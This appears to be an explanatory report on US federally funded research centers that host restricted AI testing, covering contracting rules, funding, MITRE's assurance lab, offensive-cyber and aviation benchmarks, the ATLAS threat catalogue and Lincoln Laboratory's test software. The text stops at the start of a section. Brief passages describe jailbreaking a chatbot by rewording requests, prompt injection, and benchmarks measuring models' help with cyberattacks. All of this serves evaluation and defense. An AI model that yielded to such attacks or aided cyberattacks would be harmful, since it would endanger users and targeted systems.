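# Federally funded research centers and university-affiliated laboratories as hosts of restricted AI testing in the United States

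## What these centers are and the rules they work under

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are research organizations that the United States government funds. A university, nonprofit corporation or company operates each one under a long-term agreement with a federal agency, its sponsor. University-affiliated research centers (UARCs) are university laboratories that the Department of Defense funds without competition to maintain technical skills the department needs. Agencies use both for work, including some AI testing, that they cannot easily do themselves and would rather not give to an ordinary contractor, often because it involves government or company secrets.

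Five organizations host AI testing of this kind. MITRE, a nonprofit corporation, runs six FFRDCs for a range of agencies. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization, runs four. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operates Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University operates the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Both are FFRDCs sponsored by the Department of Defense. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a UARC sponsored by the Navy.

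Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report, counts 41 FFRDCs and 12 sponsoring agencies. The centers carried out over $31 billion of federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, or 17% of the federal total, up from 5% in 1953. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government struggled to hire the scientists and engineers it needed, a difficulty that continued after the war. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, so a contractor-run center can recruit people whom an agency cannot.

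### Access in exchange for restraint

The government set out its terms in 1990 in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. An agency may use an FFRDC for a special long-term research need that its own staff and existing contractors cannot meet "as effectively". This is a fairly low bar, because the agency has to show only that nobody else would do the work as well, not that nobody else could do it.

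A center gets access "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship". It can see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary material, and work with government employees, equipment and buildings. For AI, the suppliers' data may matter most, because a center that evaluates a company's system may need training data, source code or failure records that the company would never show to a competitor.

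In return, the center must work in the public interest, with objectivity and independence. It must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. A firm that sold AI systems while advising an agency on which one to buy would have such a conflict. The center must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, but the FFRDC rule doesn't require it to disclose them to the public. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies.

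The ban on competing covers the center but not its parent organization, so MITRE or RAND may bid for federal contracts through parts of the corporation that are not FFRDCs. A center may also work for agencies other than its sponsor when companies cannot supply what those agencies need. Defense centers that function mainly as research laboratories, such as Lincoln Laboratory and SEI, have a further exemption that lets them respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or the transfer of technology. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, from the Department of War (a secondary name that the Department of Defense now uses), restates this exemption. It does not apply to MITRE's defense center or RAND's.

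Under the same order, the department may not fund a defense FFRDC if one of the center's directors or trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for board members.

### The rewrite of Part 35

Contracting officers now use the FFRDC rule in Subpart 35.4 (sections 35.401 to 35.409) of the replacement text, *FAR Overhaul*, instead of section 35.017. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to reduce the FAR to what statutes or sound purchasing require. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, announced the new Part 35 on July 24, 2025, in *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). GSA (2025), the government's central purchasing agency, counts 20 components in the new part, down from 25.

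Agencies adopted the new text before formal rulemaking began, using a "class deviation", which is an authorized departure from the regulation as printed. The Department of War told its contracting officers to use it from February 1, 2026. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that the council published a proposed rule covering Part 35 on September 18, 2026, took comments until October 19, and gave no date for a final version. Two sets of section numbers are therefore in use, and Gallo's report of May 2026 still cites the old ones.

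The substance has barely moved. A line-by-line comparison, Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), shows mostly plainer English. The access, the duties, the five-year limit and the review before renewal all survive. A few edits do more than tidy:

- The old text had it that competing with companies through privileged access was "not the Government's intent". Under the new text, centers "must not" do it. This sounds like a tightening, but sponsoring agreements or agency policies already had to ban centers from bidding against companies on federal requests for proposals.
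- For-profit organizations have dropped out of the examples of outside bodies whose work a sponsor might let a center accept, and the general policy now refers to work for other "agencies". An AI developer that wanted to pay a center directly might find less room here than before. But the list only gives examples, and the definition of a "nonsponsor" still covers organizations outside government, so the answer probably lies in each center's own agreement.
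- The old text made the sponsor responsible for checking that work from other agencies fitted the center's mission. That sentence is gone. All work must still fit the mission, but who answers for the check is less clear than it was.

### Types of center, terms and limits

The Department of Defense sorts FFRDCs into three types, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list, uses the same types. Gallo counts 26 research and development laboratories, which build and demonstrate new technology. The ten study and analysis centers analyze and advise on policy and strategy. The five systems engineering and integration centers help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems, and MITRE runs four of the five.

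A center's type affects what AI work it is likely to do. A laboratory might build a testing tool, a systems engineering center might help an agency write requirements for an AI product, and a study center might estimate how much an AI system would help someone attempting an attack. All work has to match the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency, but a sponsor can interpret each of those terms broadly, so the boundaries between types are loose.

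Every FFRDC has a written sponsoring agreement. Either the agreement or the agency's policies must state the center's purpose, arrange for an orderly end to the relationship, provide for any retained earnings, ban competition with companies for federal contracts, and specify whether the center may take outside work. An agreement lasts up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center's work, whether another source could do it, how well the center has performed and kept its objectivity, whether management controls costs, and whether the center still meets the conditions for setting one up. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew. Sponsors commonly do. MITRE has run its aviation center since 1990, and RAND has run Project Air Force since the 1940s.

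Congress adds two limits for defense centers. One is a yearly cap on staff-years of technical effort, the total working time that defense FFRDCs may spend on the department's projects. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, an undated web page, lists the cap as 6,053 staff-years, including 1,148 for the study and analysis centers. That leaves 4,905 for the other five defense centers, among them Lincoln Laboratory, SEI and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. Requests regularly far exceed the cap, and defense officials told Congress's audit office in 2018 that they put work off to later years as a result.

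AI testing at a defense FFRDC competes for a capped amount of staff time with radar, missiles and other work. An office that wants more AI testing needs either a larger allocation or a cut to other work. Work paid for by other departments, such as testing an AI system for the Department of Homeland Security, does not count toward the cap.

The other limit is that each year's defense appropriations bill since 1993 has barred the Department of Defense from establishing new FFRDCs. A permanent statute, 10 U.S.C. 4126, is milder. It bars spending defense money on an FFRDC that did not exist before June 2, 1986, until the agency head has reported to Congress and 60 days have passed. That route is of little use while Congress keeps renewing the yearly ban, so the department cannot establish an FFRDC devoted to AI testing. It has to place such work with the ten FFRDCs it already sponsors or with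 other kinds of organizations.

### How a UARC differs

No statute defines university-affiliated research centers (UARCs). The Department of Defense created the designation in 1996 for university laboratories, some of which it had worked with since the Second World War. The department's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) bases the designation on a clause of procurement law, then numbered 10 U.S.C. 2304(c)(3)(B), that lets the department skip competition to establish or maintain an essential engineering, research or development capability. To qualify, a laboratory must receive on average more than $6 million a year under that clause, or more than $2 million if it became a UARC before fiscal year 2010. Non-competitive money received under other authorities does not count toward the threshold.

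The department pays each laboratory to maintain "core competencies", the technical fields in which it commits to staying expert. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *About APL* lists eight, including air and missile defense, submarine security, space science, information technology, and the test and evaluation of strategic systems. Artificial intelligence is not listed by name, so AI work that comes to APL under the non-competitive clause has to fit a broader heading. This is not hard, because the list includes both "information technology" and "mission-related research and development".

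A UARC must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission. A university tie alone does not make a center a UARC, since universities also run Lincoln Laboratory and SEI, which are FFRDCs.

UARCs have more freedom to seek other work. Under the 2010 plan, they may compete for science and technology projects unless their contracts forbid it. In general, they may not bid against industry for development or production work that draws on expertise the department paid for through noncompetitive awards. A UARC that offers its capabilities to one industrial partner must offer them equally to all potential partners. APL, however, describes its own noncompete policies as "strict".

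The ban on new defense FFRDCs does not mention UARCs, and the Defense Department has kept adding them. Its list shows new ones at the University of Maryland in 2017, the University of Alaska in 2018 and Howard University in 2023. Howard's is for tactical autonomy, meaning military machines that act with little human control.

Official accounts disagree on how closely sponsors oversee UARC work. Gallo, drawing on a 2018 audit report, writes that the primary sponsor of a defense FFRDC must approve all work before it goes on contract, while a UARC's sponsor oversees policy and contracts more generally. But a Department of Defense web page, which must date from 2023 or later because it lists Howard's center, says that UARC sponsors approve all work too. The 2010 plan is closer to Gallo's account. Under it, the offices that award contracts check that tasks match the core competencies, and the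 primary sponsor is not to reject work from other parts of the department "without sufficient cause". Practice may have tightened since the audit, or the web page may use "approving" loosely. Looser oversight of UARCs is better documented, but it cannot safely be assumed for work that APL does today.

### The five hosts in figures

The table gives each center's federally funded research and development spending in fiscal year 2024, as Gallo reports it from National Science Foundation data. The totals for MITRE and RAND combine the spending of their centers.

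| Host | Center | Sponsor | Type | FY2024, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Defense (research and engineering) | Systems engineering and integration | 1,431.7 |
| | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security Administration | Systems engineering and integration | 281.2 |
| | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | Systems engineering and integration | 250.3 |
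| | CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | Study and analysis | 248.8 |
| | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | R&D laboratory | 163.8 |
| | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Systems engineering and integration | 23.6 |
| | **MITRE, six centers** | | | **2,399.4** |
| MIT | Lincoln Laboratory | Defense (research and engineering) | R&D laboratory | 1,360.6 |
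| Carnegie Mellon | Software Engineering Institute | Defense (research and engineering) | R&D laboratory | 147.4 |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | Study and analysis | 77.6 |
| | National Defense Research Institute | Defense (acquisition and sustainment) | Study and analysis | 71.5 |
| | Project Air Force | Air Force | Study and analysis | 47.8 |
| | Arroyo Center | Army | Study and analysis | 37.7 |
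| | **RAND, four centers** | | | **234.6** |
| Johns Hopkins | Applied Physics Laboratory | Navy | UARC | not in the FFRDC data |

The four FFRDC hosts together spend about $4.1 billion, roughly an eighth of the FFRDC total. MITRE's centers spend about ten times as much as RAND's. These figures cover all of the centers' research and development and don't list AI separately. The Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory, SEI and MITRE's largest center.

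APL is missing from the table because the underlying survey covers only FFRDCs. Gallo reports that federal obligations to individual UARCs ranged from $355,000 to $963 million in fiscal year 2023, but she does not name the UARC that received the most. Obligations are money that agencies have committed, while the table shows money that centers have spent, so the two are not directly comparable.

Lincoln Laboratory was founded in 1951, the date the Department of Defense gives. Gallo presents it as an example of the wartime origin of FFRDCs, but also names the Department of Defense as its founder, and that department did not exist during the war. MIT's wartime radar work took place in an earlier organization, the Radiation Laboratory. APL does date from the war, in 1942. MITRE's defense center dates from 1958 and SEI from 1984. For RAND's Project Air Force, Gallo gives 1946 and the department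 gives 1948.

### What AI assurance involves

AI assurance means finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system so that people have grounds to trust it in a given use. The use matters because a program that sorts maintenance records well enough for a clerk who checks every entry may not be nearly good enough to decide by itself which aircraft can fly.

Test and evaluation is the part of assurance in which people measure a system against stated requirements and judge what the measurements mean for its use. For a program that picks out vehicles in drone pictures, the requirement might be that it find nine vehicles in ten and raise few false alarms. To test it, testers would collect pictures that the developer did not use in training, have people mark the true vehicles, run the program, and count its hits, misses and false alarms. They would then break the counts down by fog, dusk,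 snow and camouflage, since a good average can hide a serious failure in one condition. In the evaluation, someone would decide whether a program that misses half of all vehicles in snow is acceptable for a unit that will use it in the desert.

Statistics limit how much such a test can establish. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails in less than about 1% of uses. They do not show that it never fails, or how it performs under conditions unlike those in the trials.

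In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They might paint a pattern on a truck's roof that makes the drone program classify the truck as a bush, or reword a dangerous request until a chatbot answers it. Because red teamers look for the worst case instead of sampling ordinary ones, a successful attack shows that a failure exists but gives little indication of how often users will meet it. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be strong, or the team may have lacked time, skill or access. The status of these centers matters because it affects access, and red teamers who can see a system's inner workings can try attacks that outsiders cannot.

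### Three kinds of restriction

Federal rules treat sharing research results as the default. Under the rewritten Part 35, research contracts must require scientific and technical reports, and agencies should pass results to other agencies and the private sector, subject to rules on national security and data protection. Some work is restricted under those rules, meaning the people doing it may not freely publish its data, methods or results. Three kinds of restricted work come up in AI testing, and they differ in who imposes the restriction and who can lift it.

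*Classified information* is information that a government official has judged would damage national security if released. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. A test of how reliably an AI program spots missile launchers in spy-satellite images would probably be classified, both because the images show what the satellites can see and because the error rate would help an adversary hide its launchers.

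*Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is unclassified information that law or policy bars from open release. Detailed test data on the vision software of an unclassified military drone could count as CUI because of export controls. Researchers without clearances may be able to work with the data on protected computers, but they cannot post it online. Defense technical documents also carry a distribution statement, a marking that specifies who may receive them. Statement A allows release to anyone, and the other statements limit the audience.

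*Company-confidential information* is protected mainly by an agreement with a business. A developer might let a center test an unreleased frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time) on condition that the center not disclose the model's internals or any unfixed weaknesses. The test may involve no government secrets. The company can waive its terms at any time, but only the government can declassify information or release it from CUI controls.

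A single project can fall under several of these rules at once. If a center tests a company's frontier model with a classified set of questions about weapons, publishing a full account would require consent from both the company, which owns the model, and the government, which owns the questions.

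## MITRE: an assurance laboratory for many agencies

MITRE's six centers work for agencies as different as the Pentagon and the Social Security Administration, and by early 2024 its engineers were getting frequent requests to assess AI systems. Bloomberg (2024) reported that these "one-off" jobs led MITRE to set up a laboratory for such work, under the robotics engineer Miles Thompson. The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab opened on March 25, 2024, at MITRE's headquarters in McLean, Virginia. It has room for 50 people and can connect another 4,000 remotely.

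When it announced the lab's opening, MITRE (2024) invited federal agencies to bring in their AI systems and promised to admit private companies soon. According to MITRE's web page *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*, the lab takes on ideas and prototypes as well as systems already in use. An agency that has not yet bought a system can use the lab to work out what to require of a supplier.

MITRE (2024) lists the lab's equipment in public slides from that August. Two rooms have instruments for observing people as they use an AI system in a mock-up of their real work, and a web-based program records how they respond to it. Staff can safely build and test language-model applications in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The lab can also use MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a cluster of 248 Nvidia H100 chips, which is ample for testing but far smaller than the clusters on which companies train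 frontier models. MITRE as a whole employed more than 800 data scientists and AI engineers in 2024, before it laid off staff the following year.

### Four steps and a hospital robot

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and three MITRE colleagues, June 2024) divides the lab's method into four steps: discover what needs assuring, characterize and rank the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. The team repeats the steps until the system reaches the level of assurance its users need. The method borrows heavily from ordinary safety engineering but also counts failures that make the system useless without hurting anyone, so being harmless is not enough to pass.

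MITRE tried the method on five systems. The fullest account is of a robot that takes hospital patients' vital signs without touching them. When a clinician gives it a task, the robot drives to the right room, finds the right patient, takes the readings with a camera and enters them in the medical record. MITRE bought the robot and wrote the software that steers it and takes the readings.

**Discovering needs.** The team first describes the job, the proposed system, the people who will use it and the ways they might misuse it. Then it looks for everything that could go wrong, using a checklist from *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), which was compiled from about 50 existing frameworks and reports. The checklist has 66 specific needs grouped into 11 categories, such as security, privacy and fairness. Some needs, such as transparency, appear under several categories.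 The checklist helps a team notice concerns outside its own specialty. With the robot, the team noted that patients and clinicians had to be willing to put up with it, which a conventional safety review could easily have missed.

**Ranking risks.** Next the team roughly estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, using experts, published evidence and early trials. Most of the robot's risks turned out to be minor, with two exceptions. If the robot mistook one patient for another, it would put readings in the wrong record, and doctors might then give the wrong treatment. The robot could also get lost, which would usually cause only delay, but the team expected it to happen often.

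The ranking depends on the mission, and Robbins and colleagues think this matters most when an agency adapts a general-purpose model. For example, a benefits office might use a language model to summarize disability claims. Researchers have long known that such models sometimes invent facts, but the office needs narrower information that no general benchmark would provide, such as how often this model leaves out the date a disability began. A claimant could lose months of payments because of that omission.

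The third step, evaluating risks, replaces estimates with measurements. Testers try each component alone, then the assembled system, then the system with its users, and finally the system in its working setting. Early in development, they may use much lighter methods, such as asking future users to react to a paper prototype. For the benefits office, testers could have the model summarize old claims that staff had already summarized by hand, then count the dates, diagnoses and amounts it got wrong or left out. They would also have to watch claims officers at work, since an officer who always checks the file can catch an error that a hurried one would pass on.

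**Managing risks.** In the last step, the team removes, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk and records what remains. The robot's designers added an independent positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS, to detect when the robot lost its way. They also designed the software so that the robot would misidentify a patient only if several unlikely, independent failures coincided. The robot checks a patient's wristband, name and date of birth.

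How often all three checks fail together depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each check wrongly passes a patient once in 100 attempts. If the errors are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01³). But a confused patient who answers to the wrong name may well agree to the wrong birth date too. If those two checks always fail together, they amount to one check, and the rate rises to one in 10,000. So testers need to measure each check by itself and also try awkward cases, such as patients who are asleep, confused or hard of hearing.

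After the redesign, the team repeated the steps because the new parts could fail in new ways, and listed 58 risks. It tested the finished robot offline, in simulation, on the real machine and with human participants, and judged the risks adequately controlled. Robbins and colleagues' account of the robot contains no trial counts or failure rates, so readers cannot check that judgment. The pilot is decent evidence that the method finds problems early enough to fix them. Because MITRE was testing its own software, the pilot is much weaker evidence of how well MITRE would perform as an outside judge of someone else's product.

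### What the agency keeps

The main product is an AI assurance plan, which stays with the system for as long as anyone uses it. Four of its 13 parts cover managing the work: the activities, the time and money for each, the people who carry out and approve them, and the organization's own AI policies. Three describe the system, its testable requirements and its risks. The other six set out how to maintain assurance after the system goes into use, with procedures for keeping records, tracking versions, approving changes, handling reported problems, monitoring performance and repeating tests.

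The benefits office would keep the plan, the evaluated system with its fixes, and a statement of how much assurance each function has reached. The office might accept the model for sorting claims but not for summarizing them. Robbins and colleagues add a fourth output, any knowledge worth reusing in other cases. The lab has a searchable knowledge base of metrics, data sets, methods and past investigations, where one agency could find lessons from another. An agency may also stop early. In the pilots, the report from the first step seemed useful by itself, because developers could learn what to worry about before they had built much.

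The six maintenance procedures may matter more than the original test. A supplier can replace the language model inside a product overnight, and test results for the old model are then weak evidence about the new one. Under the plan for the robot, staff would review each change and run automatic tests before it took effect. But the pilot team wrote these procedures without putting them into practice, so the long-term half of the method is largely untried in this case.

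Two of the other pilots produced more critical findings. In one, a company had added AI to a microscope to help pathologists find cancer, with the results displayed over the image. MITRE's team wrote software that degraded the images with the poor focus, uneven lighting, color distortion and dark edges that occur in real laboratories. The AI then had trouble identifying cells that might be cancerous. MITRE gave the company a report and suggested refining the product before any clinical use.

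The team also reviewed systems that check identity documents at airports and similar places. It found that these systems were vulnerable to falsified data and suggested looking documents up in an online database where security requirements were high. It also listed the risks of unequal face matching across demographic groups and of staff trusting the machine too much or too little. The slides include no supplier names or error rates for either case, so a hospital or airport could learn what to test for but not which product to avoid.

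Robbins and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits, including that some problems have no ready metric. In one pilot, the designers had failed to capture what experts in the field knew, which limited the validity of the system's outputs. The paper's executive summary, MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024), points to a larger gap by calling for standards to rate how consequential an AI system is and how much assurance it therefore needs. Without such standards, two agencies could follow the same four steps and accept very different amounts of assurance.

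### OCCULT: measuring help with cyberattacks

The lab's pilots tested whether a system would work for the people relying on it. Another MITRE team studied how much a language model could help an attacker. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presented a framework for measuring a model's ability in offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other people's computer systems. MITRE paid for the work from its independent research program, according to *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024), presented at a security conference the previous summer.

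Many earlier evaluations used capture-the-flag contests, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Kouremetis and colleagues objected that such contests are all-or-nothing, so a model that completes nine steps out of ten gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. They also objected that the contests often come from teaching exercises. A network's defenders learn little even from a model's success, because they cannot easily connect a classroom puzzle with an attack they might face.

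OCCULT instead classifies each test by the skill involved, the part the model plays and the amount of reasoning required. According to SC Media, the model's part can range from helping a human attacker with research to running an attack by itself. The team built three benchmarks. *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, a trade article in Cyber Security News, lists the scores for individual models.

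| Benchmark | What the model does | Some reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Actor Competency Test | Answers multiple-choice questions set in attack scenarios, with details that change between runs to defeat memorization | On 183 questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 91.8% and GPT-4o 85.2% |
| BloodHound Equivalency | Reads data about an invented organization's network and tries to match the findings of a specialist analysis program | Llama 3.1-405B found 52.5% of the high-value targets |
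| CyberLayer | Acts step by step in a simulated computer network | In one scenario Llama 3.1-70B reached the goal in 8 steps and Command R+ in 34 |

Kouremetis and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, was the first to pass 90% on the multiple-choice knowledge test. On the simulated network, models from Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral families did markedly better than earlier models. The knowledge test was one of the easier benchmarks, though. In conference slides, the team rated its reasoning demands as low and the simulation's as medium. A model can know what an attacker would do next without being able to do it, and the OCCULT paper warns that testing recall is not enough.

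Test length also matters. A 30-question version could not reliably separate an excellent model from a flawless one. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 questions correctly but got about 8% of the 183 questions wrong. A model with that error rate would still get a perfect score on 30 equally hard questions about 8% of the time.

These scores are now out of date. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from an AI security company, describes existing cyber benchmarks as gradually saturating, meaning the best models score too high for the results to distinguish them. RAND has tested whether AI helps actual people. In its first study, participants struggled even with AI assistance and showed no statistically significant gain. A later study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive abilities far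 more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

Models could therefore do very well on knowledge tests while giving novices little practical help. Substantial help came about a year later. This delay supports the OCCULT team's decision to build a simulation as well as a quiz, and suggests that a high quiz score is better read as an early warning than as a measure of present danger.

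Two members of the team, Marissa Dotter and Gianpaolo Russo, explained their plans in Infosecurity Magazine in August 2025. They wanted to make it easier to add new models to the simulation and to measure how well an AI system performs a task, how it adapts and how visible it is to defenders. They hoped to share their tools and perhaps set up a joint center for evaluating cyber agents. Speed matters because a framework that takes a year to build and publish will describe models that attackers have already replaced.

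### A language benchmark for aviation

MITRE's aviation center, which works for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a much more open test of language models. In September 2025, MITRE and the FAA introduced the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE), a benchmark for models that handle aviation text (MITRE, 2025). General benchmarks rarely cover the clipped phrases of air traffic control or the codes in accident reports.

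The tasks include answering aviation exam questions, identifying hazards, finding an aircraft's tail number in a report, labeling the parts of a controller's message and summarizing accounts of flights. The code page for MITRE's *ALUE* reports that general models struggled without guidance, often giving long or badly structured answers, but improved significantly with clear instructions and a few worked examples. An agency could therefore reject a usable product after testing it with a careless prompt, or approve one that works only with a prompt its staff would not write.

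Exam questions and tail numbers are easy to mark because an answer either matches the correct one or does not. For summaries, ALUE has a second language model break the text into separate claims and judge them. *Precision* is the share of the summary's claims that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the claims it should contain that it includes. The benchmark combines them in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose a summary makes eight claims, six of them correct, and a full summary would have made twelve. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/12, or 0.5, and F1 is 0.6.

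F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, which may not suit aviation, where inventing a runway closure and omitting one have different consequences. The sample commands on the code page use the same model, GPT-4o mini, to write the summaries and to grade them. For serious use, the developers recommend a separate judge to reduce bias.

Airlines, universities and others can download ALUE and run it on their own machines with their own data. An airline could test a model on confidential incident reports without showing them to MITRE or the FAA, provided that it ran both the model and the judge locally. MITRE made ALUE under an FAA contract, and a copyright notice on the code page requires MITRE's written permission for most uses outside government. But the project also has a separate license file and invites outside contributions, so a company would do well to read both the notice and the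 license before building on ALUE.

MITRE plans to include questions about aeronautical charts in later versions, as well as tasks in which a model must consult a flight manual to find the right flap or thrust setting. These would be closer to decisions that affect a flight.

### ATLAS and the incidents behind it

A red team testing an aviation or benefits model needs some idea of what real attackers do. MITRE publishes a free, public catalogue for this called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), modeled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS covers attackers' goals and techniques, possible defenses, and case studies of attacks that have happened or that researchers have demonstrated. One technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a chatbot will read.

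The phase of work on ATLAS that ended with the April 2026 update added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 defenses and 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Sixteen companies contributed, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Much of the new material concerns language models and AI agents (systems that can take actions by themselves). MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and users can filter techniques by maturity to separate established threats from emerging ones.

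A hospital cannot learn from the catalogue how often any of these attacks happens. It could learn this from incident reports, which MITRE launched a scheme to collect in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). Anyone may submit a report of an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE then considers the sender's organization for membership in a trusted group, and only members receive the data, with identifying details removed. According to MITRE (2024), a useful report should cover the AI components and the system affected, its users, the attacker, and how someone noticed the incident. The reports use STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, so that members can feed them into security tools they already have.

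The public therefore gets the techniques, the defenses and selected case studies, while members also get the stream of incidents. No secrecy law requires this, but few companies would report incidents if competitors and journalists could learn that, for example, someone had tricked their chatbot into leaking customer records. As a result, outside researchers cannot count the incidents or check whether ATLAS reflects them fairly. MITRE likens the scheme to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, its list of software flaws, although that list is public. MITRE runs the list for the government's cybersecurity agency, and its funding nearly lapsed in 2025.

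The scheme is also funded differently. It came out of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is privately funded and is not an FFRDC. Participating companies help decide what the center works on, so ATLAS probably describes threats to banks, software firms and large hospitals well. It may be less useful to an agency with unusual systems, such as the sensors on a warship.

### From the lab to health research and industry

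MITRE presented its McLean lab as a blueprint for others. A health care AI assurance lab opened at the University of Massachusetts in April 2024, two weeks after MITRE's. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has since explored a version for its scientists.

NIH worked with MITRE on the pilot through the health FFRDC that MITRE runs. The pilot's public record, NIH (2026), also lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Massachusetts General Hospital and four universities as partners. They used real research projects to find out what prevents scientists from building and adopting AI responsibly. NIH's summary of the results describes researchers who lack clear guidance, standard tests and shared tools, and who therefore build their own at considerable cost, with much of that work duplicating what others have done. The summary covers the conditions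 for testing AI and contains no error rates for any medical system.

NIH and MITRE recommend a permanent shared laboratory, with the working name CORAL, to produce benchmarks, test methods and guides from real projects. The case is plausible because many small research groups can't reasonably be expected to develop their own assurance methods. However, MITRE had been advocating such a laboratory for two years before the pilot's report, and a new laboratory could bring it more work. A comparison with cheaper options, such as paying an existing center to maintain a common set of tests, would make the recommendation more convincing.

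The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went further, announcing $20 million on December 22, 2025, for two new centers at MITRE. One is to raise the productivity of American manufacturing, and the other is to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattack. The $20 million is somewhat less than MITRE's existing cybersecurity FFRDC for NIST spent in fiscal year 2024.

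Both centers are to develop AI agents and encourage their adoption. They are also to develop evaluations of threats from adversaries' use of AI and of the risks of relying on insecure AI. The infrastructure center could, for example, measure whether an agent guarding a water utility's network catches intruders without mistakenly shutting down pumps. NIST links the award to the industry partnerships of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, but does not give the new centers a specific role in that testing.

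Developing and evaluating agents at the same center has practical advantages. Engineers who build an agent for a factory know where it is likely to break, and they can fix a fault the day a tester finds it. But the centers will also have agents to promote and a mandate to speed their adoption, so a utility deciding whether to install an agent would have good reason to ask for a second test by people who did not help build it.

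## MIT Lincoln Laboratory: open test software and a disputed secret review

MITRE's lab assesses AI systems for agencies. Lincoln Laboratory, the defense research center that MIT runs in Lexington, Massachusetts, has written software that program offices can use to run such tests themselves, and much of the code is public online. The laboratory's staff have also done evaluations that almost nobody outside could read. In 1998, two of its scientists joined a secret review of a program for telling warheads from decoys, and an MIT professor disputed the result. The Pentagon cleared the two scientists of misconduct in 2007, but the professor was still pressing his allegations in 2008.

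### A common interface for AI tests

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that develops software for testing AI models. *CDAO JATIC*, a web page by Kitware, which writes some of the tools, describes defense testing as fragmented. It says different programs built their own tools, with few guarantees that the tools were mature or would work together.

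CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists the tools and their developers. IBM supplied a library of attacks on AI models and defenses against them, and Kitware supplied a program that simulates the effects of camera sensors. The slides credit MIT with the "jatic toolbox", a set of common definitions that other tools can follow, and the rAI Toolbox, which alters images to test how well a model performs on them. Lincoln now publishes the common definitions as MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering).

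MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains in its documentation for MAITE that testers can typically use a given model with a given dataset, alter the data and score the result with the metrics they choose, but only after someone writes code to translate between the parts. For example, a model might take brightness values from 0 to 1 while the dataset stores them from 0 to 255, or it might output "7" where the dataset has "truck". This code takes time to write, breaks easily and is often poorly documented.

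MAITE separates a test into a dataset, a model, an augmentation (a deliberate change to the images) and a metric. It specifies the inputs and outputs of each part and leaves the inner workings to the developer. Five models and eight datasets could need 40 translators, one for each pair. With a shared standard, they need at most 13, one for each model and dataset. A tester can then replace only the model, so that any change in the score comes from the model.

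Other developers have adopted the MAITE standard. JATIC's page for an add-on to Kitware's sensor program describes code that follows MAITE's rules for datasets and augmentations. This is decent evidence that the interface works outside the laboratory that wrote it, although Kitware belongs to the same Pentagon program.

A common interface ensures that the parts of a test fit together, but not that the test makes sense. For example, it would accept pictures of trucks in a desert as test data for a model meant for the Arctic.

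### Testing an image classifier step by step

Suppose an office wants to know whether a model that sorts drone pictures into trucks, tanks and buses will still work in haze.

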